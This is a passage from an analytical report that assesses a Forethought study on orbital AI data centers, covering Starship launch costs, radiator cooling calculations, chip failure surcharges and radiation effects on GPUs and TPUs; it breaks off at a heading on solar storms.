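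The model also omits the cost of developing Starship and of building the factories and launch towers. A company deciding whether to launch one more satellite can ignore money it has already spent, but investors will eventually want that money back. Each billion dollars recovered over 1,000 flights adds about $7 per kilogram.

### Starship's flights since the report

Forethought counted 11 Starship flights as of early 2026. SpaceX had caught the booster on three of them with two mechanical arms on the launch tower, a maneuver Forethought called semi-routine. The upper stage had survived reentry and splashed down under control, but SpaceX had never caught or reused one.

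Flight 12, on 22 May 2026, the day the report came out, introduced a larger version of the rocket, Version 3. The upper stage did well, but Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026) reports that one of the booster's 33 engines shut down on the way up and more failed when it tried to fly back. On Flight 13, on 24 July, the booster's landing burn appeared to fail, and the booster exploded as it hit the Gulf of Mexico (Cameron and Kovac, *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight*, 2026). The upper stage released the first 20 Starlink V3 satellites on a path just short of orbit.

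Starship first reached orbit on Flight 14, on 28 September, and left 26 working satellites there (Bilén, 2026, *Starship’s first orbital flight put heat shield to the test*). SpaceX had planned a mission of about ten hours, which Billings (2026), in *SpaceX’s Starship lifts off in make-or-break orbital test flight*, called a chance to show what the rocket could do. One of the upper stage's engines shut down early during the climb, and SpaceX brought the stage down in the Pacific after about three hours. Both stages splashed down under control.

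On Flight 15, which launched on 13 November, SpaceX tried to catch both the booster and the upper stage. The booster diverted to the sea after a low-fuel alarm. The upper stage released another 26 satellites and returned to Texas the next afternoon, where the tower caught it 22.5 hours after launch. This was the harder of the two catches, and SpaceX had never attempted it before (Wall, 2026, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*). It was also the first time SpaceX had recovered a Starship from orbit (CBS News, 2026, *SpaceX pulls off dramatic midair catch of Starship rocket*). Starship had not flown again by 5 December. SpaceX plans to attempt both catches again on Flight 16, no earlier than 16 December.

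SpaceX's catch of Ship 42, a Starship upper stage, removed one of the largest doubts about Forethought's second premise, that Starship will lower launch costs to about $100 per kilogram. It showed that an upper stage can return from orbit to its launch site intact. But the cost formula depends on how many times a stage flies, and Ship 42 has flown once and will not fly again. Elon Musk says that it will go on display as a museum piece, according to Wall (2026), in *SpaceX will retire 1st Starship upper stage ever caught by 'chopsticks'*. The first upper stage to be caught is an obvious choice for a museum, so the decision doesn't imply that SpaceX found serious damage, but it does mean that SpaceX has yet to reuse an upper stage.

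The booster has made less progress than the upper stage this year. SpaceX has flown two boosters a second time, one more than Forethought counted, after gaps of 131 and 221 days. Both were the previous version, and neither flew a third time. SpaceX hasn't caught a booster since March 2025, and it has lost all four Version 3 boosters at sea, the last two after controlled splashdowns. Forethought's formula gives $361 per kilogram for two flights per booster and one per upper stage, the most reuse SpaceX has achieved. That figure assumes a payload of 180 tonnes, about four times the heaviest load so far.

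### The heat shield

An upper stage in low orbit travels at nearly eight kilometers per second. When it reenters the atmosphere, the air in front of it heats its underside to more than 1,400°C. Tiles protect Starship's steel body, and their condition after landing will largely determine how much refurbishment costs. Musk has called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem" for the rocket.

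Starship's heat shield has clearly improved. Lapointe (2026), in *Starship’s Heat Shield Looked Great After Flight 13*, compared images from four flights and found far less tile loss and damage on Flights 12 and 13 than on Flights 10 and 11. Version 3 has differently shaped tiles and better clips to hold them on. SpaceX reported that the shield was intact after Flight 13.

Three outside specialists who studied images of the same stage were less impressed. Dan Rasky, who worked on heat shield materials at NASA for nearly forty years, told Ars Technica that the current design is "a dead-end for all missions that require full and rapid reusability". Rasky, former astronaut Charles Camarda, and Charles Miller, who led the Trump administration's NASA transition team, saw signs of cracked tiles and broken edges. They also saw white streaks that seemed to start at the joints between tiles, where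 hot gas may have got in. They consider the design a step forward from the Space Shuttle's but think it relies on the same basic solution, and they want SpaceX to try a different one.

They relied on drone footage of a stage floating in the Indian Ocean, which makes it hard to assess the tiles' condition. The splashdown itself could have caused some of the cracks, though it is less likely to have caused the streaks. Their objection is also to rapid reuse rather than reuse in general. SpaceX wants to fly the same rocket again within hours, and it can't do that with a shield that needs inspection and repair after every flight.

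Forethought's cost model doesn't require stages to fly again quickly. A stage that spent a month in the workshop would give the same cost per kilogram as one that flew again the next day, provided the repairs cost the same. But it would fly less often, which limits how fast SpaceX could build up computing in orbit, and long repairs tend to be expensive. The $3 million available for refurbishment in the ten-flight case would pay 180 people for one month, at $200,000 per person per year, with nothing left for parts. That could be enough to replace some tiles, but not to take the heat shield apart and rebuild it.

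Flight 15 gave SpaceX its first chance to examine a dry heat shield that had been to orbit. Photographs of Ship 42 show a missing tile, scuff marks, rainbow-tinted steel and possible cracks, according to Lausson's article *Ship 42* (2026) for the French site Numerama. One missing tile is good by the standards of earlier flights. Steel takes on a rainbow tint when it gets hot, but photographs can't show whether the heat weakened it. SpaceX's engineers presumably know much more by now. The best public evidence will be how soon another recovered upper stage flies, and how much of its shield SpaceX replaces first.

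### Objections to the $100 figure

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly disputed Forethought's treatment of cooling, solar cells and reliability, and did not dispute the $100 figure. One objected more broadly that a project this complicated would run into problems that don't appear in a model on paper. That objection applies to Starship at least as much as to the satellites. In reply to another reader, one author acknowledged that Starship's timelines are difficult to forecast.

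Google's researchers forecast a slower decline. Their paper on Project Suncatcher extrapolates from past launch prices and finds that the price might fall to $200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s. Forethought's $100 is a cost rather than a price, so both figures could be right if SpaceX charged about twice what it spent. The dates are harder to reconcile, because Forethought's forecast of three to five years from early 2026 falls between 2029 and 2031, several years before Google's.

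SpaceX's record on deadlines supports the later date. In November 2024 Kathy Lueders, then the general manager of its Texas launch site, said the company hoped to catch an upper stage within about six months and to launch as many as 25 Starships in 2025. It launched five that year and took two years to make the catch, about four times as long as it had hoped. Forethought added only a year or two to Musk's forecast, which is a small adjustment by comparison.

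There is also a case for the earlier date. SpaceX could cut launch costs substantially without flying each stage ten times. By Forethought's formula, a booster that flew ten times with an upper stage that flew three times would cost $140 per kilogram to launch, provided the payload reached 150 tonnes and refurbishment stayed cheap. SpaceX also wants 100,000 Starlink V3 satellites in orbit, so it can keep flying and improving Starship without waiting for data center customers, much as it did with Falcon and the earlier Starlinks. Starship's second orbital flight came less than seven weeks after its first. Launch costs could reach $100 per kilogram around 2030, but only if the next four years go considerably better than the last two.

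### Rival rockets

If Starship fails or stalls, no other rocket is likely to replace it before the 2030s. The closest is Blue Origin's New Glenn, which landed its first booster in November 2025 and can carry 45 tonnes to low Earth orbit. Blue Origin has also announced a larger version that would carry more than 70 tonnes, perhaps in 2027. But the company shelved a reusable upper stage after studying it for four years, so each flight uses up a new upper stage.

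New Glenn has practically no way to reach $100 per kilogram. At that price, a flight carrying 45 tonnes would have to cost $4.5 million in total, including the new upper stage, the propellant and a share of the booster. A flight of the larger version would have to cost about $7 million. Forethought's estimate for Starship's upper stage alone is $30 million. New Glenn's upper stage is smaller and should cost less, but it would have to cost less than a quarter as much.

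By June 2026, New Glenn had stopped flying. Blue Origin promised that month to resume flights by the end of the year, according to Spaceflight Now. Even if New Glenn returned promptly, it would still be far from limiting SpaceX's prices for heavy cargo.

China's Long March 9 is closer to Starship in size, with a planned payload of 150 tonnes. As of early 2026, its first flight was expected between 2030 and 2033. Development would continue after that, as it has for Starship since its first flight in April 2023. The European, Japanese and Indian space agencies have nothing comparable in development. Long March 9 could eventually make orbital data centers affordable for Chinese companies, but it would do little to lower launch prices for American companies because US export controls keep American satellites off Chinese rockets.

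## Cooling computers in a vacuum

Cheap launches would also make it easier to keep orbital computers cool, because the radiators that shed their heat add weight to every satellite. Parrack and Moorhouse calculate that cooling is not the fatal flaw many skeptics consider it to be. The calculation mostly holds up, although it contains an error and relies on a kind of radiator that nobody has flown at the necessary size.

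On Earth, a data center blows air or pumps liquid past its chips and releases the heat into the atmosphere. Forethought estimates that Google and Meta, which do this about as efficiently as anyone, use 7–10% of their electricity for cooling, and that cooling makes up perhaps 15–20% of a facility's construction cost. A satellite can also pump liquid past its chips, but in a vacuum its radiators can release the heat only as infrared light.

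The coldness of space makes little difference to how well a radiator cools. Li, on a personal blog, calculates that a radiator at 77°C gives off about 850 watts per square meter and absorbs about three-millionths of a watt from the background glow of deep space. Cooling depends on how hot the radiator is and how much heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth.

### How much heat a panel sheds

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates per square meter:

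P = εσT⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), σ is a constant equal to 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and ε is the emissivity, which is 1 for a perfect emitter and lower for real surfaces. Because radiated power depends on the fourth power of T, going from 20°C to 40°C raises the temperature in kelvins by 7% but the radiated power by 30%.

Appendix E of Forethought's report applies the law to a flat panel that radiates from both faces. The panel has a coat of white spacecraft paint with an emissivity of 0.92. At 20°C, each square meter of panel emits

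2 × 0.92 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 293.15⁴ ≈ 770 W

The panel also absorbs heat. Its paint takes in 9% of the sunlight that hits it, or 123 watts with one face in full sun, and Forethought adds 14 watts for infrared and reflected sunlight from the Earth. Subtracting these 137 watts leaves net cooling of 633 watts. At 40°C, the panel emits 1,003 watts, for a net of 866.

The 14 watts is too low. A reader, David Denkenberger, pointed out two mistakes when Forethought's report was discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum. White paint reflects most sunlight, but a surface absorbs infrared about as readily as it emits it, so the panel takes in 92% of the Earth's infrared, not 9%. Forethought had also counted emission from both faces of the panel but the Earth's heat on only one. With both corrections, the panel absorbs 248 watts and sheds a net 522 watts at 20°C, or 755 at 40°C. Starcloud's white paper,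 *Why we should train AI in space* by Feilden, Oltean and Johnston (2024), also gives 633 watts, so the error may predate Forethought's report.

Parrack accepted the correction to the infrared term and estimated its effect at about 1% of the total cost of an orbital data center. He also suggested turning the radiators edge-on to the Sun, in the shade of the solar panels, which he estimated would bring the figure back up to 650 watts. In the last reply, Denkenberger doubted that this would help, because the radiators would then face solar panels that are warmer than the Earth.

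### From area to weight

Launch cost depends on weight, so the useful measure of a radiator is how many watts it sheds per kilogram. Forethought considers two designs. The conservative one is a sheet of carbon-fiber composite 1.5 millimeters thick, which weighs 2.4 kilograms per square meter. Pumps, pipes and coolant bring that to 3.6 kilograms. Each square meter sheds 633 watts, or about 175 watts per kilogram. The lighter design is a carbon-fiber honeycomb that weighs 2.4 kilograms per square meter including plumbing. It runs at 40°C and sheds about 360 watts per kilogram.

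For one megawatt of heat, the radiators would have these sizes:

| Radiator | Net heat shed (W/m²) | W/kg | Panel area (m²) | Mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | about 200 | 13 | about 5,000 | 77 |
| Conservative design, 20°C | 633 | 175 | 1,580 | 5.7 |
| Same, with corrected absorption | 522 | 145 | 1,915 | 6.9 |
| Lighter design, 40°C | 866 | 360 | 1,155 | 2.8 |
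| Same, with corrected absorption | 755 | 315 | 1,325 | 3.2 |

The space station's radiators, in the first row, show why early estimates of cooling in orbit looked so bad. The panels weigh 14–17 kilograms per square meter, by Forethought's figures, and run cold. NASA's *Active Thermal Control System (ATCS) Overview* (2021) describes closed loops of pumped fluid that carry heat out of the station. The outdoor loops use ammonia, which leaves the radiators at about −40°C. According to *Thermal/Vacuum Testing of an International Space Station Active Thermal Control System Radiator* (1996), one difficulty is that for half an hour of every orbit the surroundings are cold enough to freeze ammonia (−77.7°C). A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit would mostly avoid these temperature swings.

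The improvement from 13 to 175 watts per kilogram comes from running the panels warmer, which roughly triples the heat they shed per square meter, and from making them about four times lighter. The gain from warmer panels follows from simple physics, and computers tolerate warmth better than astronauts do. The weight reduction is an engineering estimate and much less certain.

### How hot the radiator can run

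A hotter radiator could be smaller still, but heat flows from the chips to the radiator only if the chips are hotter. Forethought says that modern chips slow themselves down at around 83–85°C and that the coolant is typically 15–25°C cooler than the chip. That limits the coolant to perhaps 40–60°C.

The upper end of that range may not be worth reaching. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) estimates that raising the coolant from 45°C to 60°C makes Nvidia's Rubin chip use 29% more energy for the same output, because hot transistors leak more current and need a higher voltage to stay reliable. By Forethought's formula, the same change increases the heat each square meter of radiator sheds by only about a quarter. The satellite would therefore need a slightly larger radiator and more solar panels. The exact numbers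 are uncertain because the paper extrapolates from a single published operating point, but there seems to be little to gain far above 45°C.

A heat pump could get around the limit by using electricity to move heat from cool chips to a hot radiator, as a refrigerator does. Parrack and Moorhouse decided after a first-pass analysis that this wasn't worth the trouble, and their figures support that conclusion. To take in one megawatt of heat at 40°C and deliver it at 80°C, where a panel sheds 1,485 watts per square meter, even a perfect pump would need 128 kilowatts of electricity, which becomes heat as well. The lighter radiator would shrink from 1,155 to 760 square meters and lose 0.95 tonnes, but the extra solar panels would add about 1.1 tonnes, even using the lighter of Forethought's two arrays. A real pump might need twice as much electricity, and it would have moving parts that nobody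 could repair.

### Why Turyshev's radiator is bigger

Turyshev calculates that a megawatt of computing needs 2,500 square meters of radiator, or one square meter for every 400 watts. That is about twice the area of Forethought's lighter design, although Turyshev assumes a much hotter radiator (77°C). Tomaswick (2026), in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*, presents the figure as part of a physical barrier to putting data centers in orbit.

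Most of the gap comes from how the two calculations count area. Turyshev's formula has no factor of two for a panel's second face, so his 2,500 square meters is the total radiating area. If both faces radiate, 1,250 square meters of panel would radiate the same heat. Tomaswick describes the figure as 2,500 square meters of panels, which is right only if the panels radiate from one side.

The other differences are real disagreements about engineering. Turyshev adds 25% to the heat load for pumps, power conversion and the rest of the satellite, which Appendix E leaves out. He assumes that other parts of the satellite block 15% of the radiator's view of space, and that each face absorbs 150 watts per square meter. Changing his assumptions to Forethought's one at a time gives:

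| Assumption changed, keeping those above | Panel area for 1 MW of computing (m²) |
|---|---|
| Turyshev's base case | 2,500 |
| Both faces radiate | 1,250 |
| No extra heat from the rest of the satellite | 1,000 |
| Unblocked view and slightly better paint | 790 |
| Forethought's original absorbed heat | 700 |
| Radiator at 40°C instead of 77°C | 1,155 |
| Radiator at 20°C | 1,580 |

Turyshev is more cautious than Forethought about everything except temperature. He notes that a radiator at 77°C leaves little room for a temperature difference between it and the chips. With a gap of 15–25 degrees, the chips would be at 92–102°C, above the point at which Forethought expects them to slow down. If Turyshev's radiator ran at 40°C and used both faces, it would need about 2,340 square meters of panel, twice Forethought's figure for the same temperature. Turyshev's assumptions about the extra heat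 and the blocked view are more realistic, since a satellite has to power its own pumps and radios, and parts of it will always block some of the radiator's view.

The difference in weight matters more. Turyshev assumes 5 kilograms per square meter, within a range of 2 to 10, so his radiator weighs 12.5 tonnes per megawatt and sheds 80 watts of computing heat per kilogram. Part of that weight is protection against punctures. Small meteoroids and debris can pierce a coolant channel, and the expected number of hits is proportional to the radiator's area. If a 25-square-meter radiator had a 1% chance of a puncture during its mission, one a hundred times larger would have a 63% chance of at least one. A large radiator therefore needs separate sections with valves between them, so that one leak doesn't drain the whole system. Forethought's allowance for plumbing covers loops, pumps and trunk lines,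 but Appendix E doesn't mention punctures.

### What the radiators cost

In Forethought's conservative scenario, with launches at $250 per kilogram, the radiators make up 13% of the satellite's mass and 4.5% of the total cost. In the middle scenario, at $100 per kilogram, they make up 8% of the mass and about 2% of the cost. Based on the report's totals, the radiators cost roughly $2.2 billion per gigawatt in the conservative scenario and $0.7 billion in the middle one. Forethought estimates that cooling on Earth costs about $3 billion per gigawatt and concludes that cooling could be cheaper in orbit.

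That conclusion is doubtful. Denkenberger later wrote in Forethought's forum discussion that a study by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory implied that cooling on the ground costs about $0.7 billion per gigawatt, and that a data center able to run as warm as Forethought's satellites might not need chillers. At $0.7 billion, cooling in orbit would cost as much as on Earth in the middle scenario and three times as much in the conservative one. Denkenberger still agreed with the more important point, that cooling doesn't ruin the economics of orbital data centers.

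At a launch price of $250 per kilogram, launching Turyshev's heavier radiator would cost about $1.7 billion more per gigawatt than launching the conservative design. At $100 per kilogram, it would cost about $1 billion more than launching the lighter design. These sums are noticeable but small next to the $25.6 billion that Forethought allows for the computing hardware.

The price of building the radiators could matter more than the price of launching them. Forethought's figures imply that a finished radiator costs at most about $380 per kilogram in the conservative scenario and $250 in the middle one, even if none of that money pays for launch. Either price would be low for spacecraft hardware. At $2,000 per kilogram, the lighter radiator would cost $5.5 billion per gigawatt to build and the conservative one over $11 billion. For radiators, mass production may be just as important as launch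 cost, which Forethought calls "the most sensitive parameter by far".

In Forethought's worst case, nobody improves on the radiator designs of the 1990s. That would add over $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, $3.5 billion at $100 and $1.7 billion at $50. Each sum would cover the launch of about 34,000 extra tonnes. But at the Space Station's 13 watts per kilogram, a gigawatt of computing would need 77,000 tonnes of radiator, about 71,000 more than the conservative design. Launching the difference would cost nearly $18 billion at $250 per kilogram.

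The worst case probably keeps the station's heavy panels but runs them at 20°C. At that temperature, panels of 17 kilograms per square meter, with Forethought's usual allowance for plumbing, would add $8.6 billion, and they also match the other two figures. The assumption is sensible because there is no reason to run a data center's radiators as cold as the station's, but it means the $8 billion is a worst case only for materials.

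### Using the back of the solar panel

Gaalema and colleagues propose using the back of the solar panel as the radiator, instead of adding a separate one. A good solar cell in orbit turns sunlight into about 370 watts of electricity per square meter, and a surface a little above room temperature radiates slightly more than that from one side. The back of the panel is therefore about the right size to shed the heat from all the electricity the front produces.

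Their panel is 1.7 meters square and just over 6 millimeters thick. It has solar cells on the front, a one-kilowatt computer in the middle and a radiator on the back that runs at about 35°C. Between the computer and the radiator is a vapor chamber, a flat sealed container with a little water in it. The water boils near the chips, condenses on the cooler parts of the chamber and soaks back through a wick, which spreads the heat across the panel without a pump. The chips would run at about 41°C, compared with 85–90°C in an ordinary liquid-cooled data center. In this design the solar cells can't shed heat from the back, so they run at 66°C instead of 27°C and convert 27% of the sunlight instead of 30%.

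The radiator in this design weighs about 7 kilograms per kilowatt, more than either of Forethought's. The design saves weight elsewhere by using the radiator as the frame for the solar cells, which then need almost no structure of their own. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that a complete satellite would weigh about 9 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, while Turyshev expects 34 to 59. Gaalema and colleagues cite a SpaceX goal of 100 to 150 kilowatts per ton, or roughly 7 to 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Turyshev's radiator alone would weigh more than that. One Starship could carry a 16-megawatt satellite, which would unroll into a strip about 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long.

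The design exists only on paper and assumes that somebody develops custom versions of nearly every part, including the chips and the solar cells. It would save about 26 kilograms per kilowatt compared with the satellite in Forethought's middle scenario, which is worth $2,600 at a launch price of $100 per kilogram. The solar cells could cancel out that saving, because Gaalema and colleagues guess that they might eventually cost $5 to $15 per watt, or at least $5,000 per kilowatt. But Gaalema and colleagues call their prices very rough, and they expect silicon cells like Starlink's to cost about as much, far more than the $0.75 per watt that Forethought assumes. A startup, Sophia Space, is developing similar tiles that would join into arrays of up to 2,500.

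### What has been built

The best evidence from orbit is the Space Station, which sheds about 70 kilowatts of heat, according to Li. A gigawatt is about 14,000 times that, but a constellation would divide it among thousands of satellites. A satellite with 100 kilowatts of computing, the size Turyshev uses for his reference constellation, would have to shed less than twice as much heat as the station. Doing so with a radiator a tenth of the weight is unproven. Google's prototype satellite has to switch off its four chips after 15 minutes to avoid overheating, which shows that even a kilowatt requires a purpose-built radiator.

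A single large station, like the one Starcloud proposes, would be harder to cool. Denkenberger estimated that its coolant pipes would have to start out about a meter wide, which would make them heavy and create a single point of failure. Parrack agreed and guessed that the design isn't viable in the near term.

NASA has ground-tested the material that Forethought is counting on, but for spacecraft with nuclear-electric engines, which also produce a lot of waste heat. Hyers, Tomboulian and colleagues write in *Lightweight, High-Temperature Radiator for Space Propulsion* that the radiator can account for 40% or more of the mass of these spacecraft's power systems. Coatings already radiate almost as well as physics allows, so saving more weight requires hotter radiators or lighter materials. At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, Craven, SanSoucie and colleagues wove fins from carbon fibers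 that conduct heat very well and brazed them to a metal heat pipe (*Lightweight Damage Tolerant Radiators for In-Space Nuclear Electric Power and Propulsion*, 2014). One fin shed 38.1 kilowatts of heat per kilogram, about ten times as much as a fin made of molybdenum, a heat-resistant metal.

However, the heat pipe ran at 600°C, and a surface at 40°C emits only about a sixtieth as much heat. At 40°C, the same fin would radiate around 630 watts per kilogram, before subtracting the heat it absorbs. That is close to the 540 Forethought assumes for its lighter panel without plumbing, so the material looks good enough. But the test covered one bare fin, without the pumps, joints, folding mechanism and puncture protection that make up much of a real radiator's weight.

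Forethought itself reads Marshall's tests as implying about 90 watts per kilogram for a complete system at moderately warm temperatures. That is half of Forethought's conservative figure and close to Turyshev's 80, which makes 80 to 90 the best-supported range for a first generation of carbon-fiber radiators. Forethought acknowledges that engineers have demonstrated the coating, the lightweight panels and the warmer operation only separately. Nobody has yet combined them in a radiator at the scale an orbital data center would need.

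## Chips that fail and cannot be repaired

Nobody can replace broken chips in orbit, and Forethought considers this one of the two hardest problems for orbital data centers, along with slow links between satellites. It expects a fleet to lose 9% of its chips each year, which it calls chip bleed. To compensate, it adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips.

On Earth, operators plan for broken chips. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a language model on 60 servers, each with eight graphics processors (GPUs, the most common AI chips), with four more servers in reserve. Hardware problems came up almost every week. Each time, the team replaced the faulty server with a spare and restarted training from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Technicians can then fix the faulty server and return it to use.

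On Earth, a repaired server goes back to the same power supply and cooling system. In Forethought's middle scenario, a dead one-kilowatt chip in orbit also wastes about 35 kilograms of satellite. Launching that mass costs about $3,500 at $100 per kilogram, not counting the price of the solar panels and radiators. The chip costs far more than that, but an operator on Earth loses the chip too, so Forethought adds its surcharge only to the other hardware.

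### Where the 9% comes from

The failure rate comes from Meta, which trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Over 54 days, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Forethought describes all 419 as hardware failures, but Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), attributes 54 of them to software bugs and 35 to network switches and cables. Faulty GPUs caused 148, and faults in the fast memory mounted beside each processor caused another 72. Those two categories reproduce Forethought's figure:

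(148 + 72) × (365 ÷ 54) ÷ 16,384 = 9.1% a year

Counting every interruption would give 17%.

Meta counted interruptions, though, and didn't report how many GPUs were permanently broken. One bad machine can cause several interruptions, and a restart fixes some faults, so permanent losses were probably below 9% a year, by an unknown amount. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times, but more than three chips may have failed permanently, because software can drop a broken server from a job without anyone repairing it.

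Meta's newer data point to a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. GPU and memory faults caused 30% of these interruptions, which works out to about 3% of GPUs a year at eight GPUs per server. Meta had fixed some common faults, but it had also become quicker to remove GPUs that showed problems. Removing a suspect GPU does little harm on Earth, where a technician can test it and put it back, but in orbit the chip is lost.

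The same paper's figure for larger clusters is less encouraging. With 100,000 GPUs, something fails every 18 minutes, which is about 6.4 failures per 1,000 servers per day. If GPUs and their memory caused the same share of those failures, the yearly rate would again be almost 9%.

Forethought's figure also leaves out some failures that would matter more in orbit. In the Llama 3 job, power supplies, main processors, drives and other parts that a whole server shares caused 14 interruptions. If each had permanently disabled a server with eight GPUs, the yearly loss would have been 4.6 percentage points higher. A satellite could carry backups for some of these parts, but they would add weight. Entire satellites will fail too. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) sets a target of losing no more than 1–3% of 100-kilowatt satellites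 each year.

Forethought is inconsistent about what the 9% covers. In one passage, it includes mechanical failures and latchup, a short circuit that a particle of radiation can trigger inside a chip. In another, Forethought says its model leaves out chips lost to radiation. The second description fits the numbers better, since GPU and memory faults on the ground already account for the whole 9%.

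Orbit has some advantages for hardware, such as no dust or humidity. Overall, 9% is a reasonable guess for the failure rate in a first generation of satellites, but 3% or 15% would not be surprising. Turyshev assumes 12% for a five-kilowatt computing module and describes his rates as design inputs rather than flight statistics.

### How much extra hardware to launch

The 38% surcharge is harder to defend than the 9%. Forethought calculates that 38% of chips will have failed after five years and uses the same percentage for the extra hardware to buy, but an operator would need more than that. Because about 62% of chips survive, having 100 working at the end of year five requires launching 100 ÷ 0.624, or about 160, which is 60% extra.

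Most operators would need less, because most of the chips work for most of the five years. The average share in working order is

(1 − 0.91⁵) ÷ (5 × −ln 0.91) = 79.7%

An operator who wants the equivalent of 100 chips on average therefore has to launch about 125, or 25% extra. With Forethought's figure of 38% extra, the operator would have more capacity than needed for the first 3.4 years and too little after that.

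| Yearly loss | Basis | Working after five years | Average over five years | Extra hardware to match the average | Extra hardware for full capacity in year five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Meta's later job | 86% | 93% | 8% | 16% |
| 9% | Forethought | 62% | 80% | 25% | 60% |
| 12% | Turyshev | 53% | 74% | 35% | 89% |
| 17% | All Llama 3 interruptions | 39% | 65% | 54% | 154% |

The average is the right measure for a company that runs AI models and is paid per request, since it cares about the total number of requests it can answer. But a customer who rents a fixed amount of computing for five years needs the full amount even in the last year. If all of it comes from a single batch of satellites, the operator has to launch 60% extra computing capacity.

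A large operator could avoid most of that by launching satellites steadily. If it replaces a fifth of its fleet each year, it always has satellites of every age, and its total capacity stays at about 80% of what it launched. It can guarantee a fixed amount of computing by launching 25% more capacity than that amount. The 60% figure applies mainly to chips that have to work side by side, such as a training cluster that can't easily take in new satellites.

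Chips also lose value as better ones come out, so a failure in year five costs less than one in year one. Forethought says that new chips do five to ten times as much work per watt every few years. Turyshev gives a formula for the value of computing that suffers both failures and obsolescence. If λ is the failure rate, g is the rate at which newer chips improve and T is the satellite's life, the value of each kilowatt launched is proportional to

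(1 − e^(−(λ + g)T)) ÷ (λ + g)

For a fivefold improvement every four years, g is 0.40. The 9% loss then removes only 14% of the fleet's value over five years, and 17% extra hardware makes up for it.

So for most customers, the surcharge should be closer to 25% than 38%, which makes orbit look somewhat better in Forethought's cost comparison. Forethought also assumes that operators in orbit and on Earth spend the same on chips. At a 9% failure rate, keeping 100 chips running on Earth for five years takes about 47 replacements, while the fleet in orbit needs only 25 extra chips. The assumption therefore favors Earth, unless the manufacturer replaces broken chips for free.

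### Lasting damage from radiation

Radiation affects chips in two ways. Over the years, it builds up electric charge in their insulating layers until the chips leak current and eventually stop working. A single particle can also flip a bit, changing a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, without damaging the chip. Engineers can make chips that resist both effects, but van Berkel rules them out for cheap orbital computing because they are expensive, slower and several generations behind. Orbital data centers will therefore have to use roughly the same chips as data centers on Earth.

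Lasting damage depends on the total dose, which engineers measure in rads, and the dose depends heavily on altitude. Higher orbits come closer to the inner Van Allen belt, a region where Earth's magnetic field traps fast protons. Behind 10 millimeters of aluminum, Forethought estimates the following doses:

| Altitude | Dose per year (rads) | Dose in five years (rads) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 km | about 50 | about 250 |
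| 550 km, sun-synchronous | about 150 | about 750 |
| 800 km | 1,000–2,000 | 5,000–10,000 |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google tested how much radiation the company's Trillium TPU could withstand. They put the chip and its host computer in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis, and ran memory tests, calculations and a working AI model during the exposure. The memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads, almost three times the expected five-year dose. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose tested and 20 times the expected dose. Forethought also cites NASA tests in which Nvidia GPUs survived 6,000 rads without permanent failures.

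These margins are comfortable for a low orbit, but Google tested only one chip up to the highest dose, so it could easily have missed a failure that might affect one chip in a hundred. A proton beam also can't reproduce the heavier particles in cosmic rays, which are more likely to cause latchup.

The margins disappear in higher orbits. At 800 kilometers, a satellite would reach the dose that disturbed Trillium's memory within one to two years. SpaceX's license for Starmind allows orbits up to 1,002 kilometers. Forethought says the flow of trapped protons rises about tenfold for every 300 kilometers of altitude, which would mean roughly 5,000 to 9,000 rads a year at that height. Within about three years, a satellite there would exceed the highest dose Google tested. Thicker shielding would help, and Forethought finds it cheap compared with the chips. At $500 per kilogram, launching a 20-millimeter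 shell would cost about $200,000, for a satellite carrying $9 million of chips.

### Flipped bits

Forethought expects bit flips to be manageable because computers can detect and correct most of them. An error-correcting code stores a few extra bits with each block of data that let the computer work out which bit flipped. The standard kind corrects one flipped bit per block, detects two, and takes about 12.5% more storage. Forethought estimates that each GPU would have only 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable memory errors a year.

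Google's beam test implies far more uncorrectable errors for its own chip, Trillium. The chip had one uncorrectable memory error for every 44 rads, or 3.4 a year at 150 rads a year. Forethought's appendix also attributes to Google a rate of one uncorrectable error per 10 million inferences. At Google's assumed pace of one inference per second, that is about three errors a year, at least 30 times Forethought's estimate.

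Silent errors, which give a wrong result without warning, were even more common, occurring about once every 17 rads, or nine times per chip per year. Most came from the processor's logic and the small memory built into it, so error-correcting codes in the main memory wouldn't have caught them.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the risk at about one in three million inferences and consider that probably acceptable, but they say the effect on training needs more study. Forethought doesn't expect a problem for inference or training.

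Training looks harder than Forethought suggests. The beam results imply that 16,384 Trillium chips training a model together in orbit would have an uncorrectable memory error every nine minutes and a silent error every four. Meta's training job of the same size stopped about once every three hours. A conventional training job has to restart all its chips after each stop. Salpekar and colleagues found that with a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart, 100,000 GPUs would do useful work only 44% of the time. They raised this to 80% by letting most of the chips keep working while one group recovers. An operator in orbit would need something similar.

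Silent errors are worse because nobody knows when to restart. In Meta's later job, numerical problems, including silent errors, caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. Finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion parameters suddenly jumped to enormous values. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends several layers of protection, including repeating critical calculations and checking whether results are plausible. Repeating every calculation would halve the useful output, so operators would have to choose which ones to repeat.

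### Solar storms

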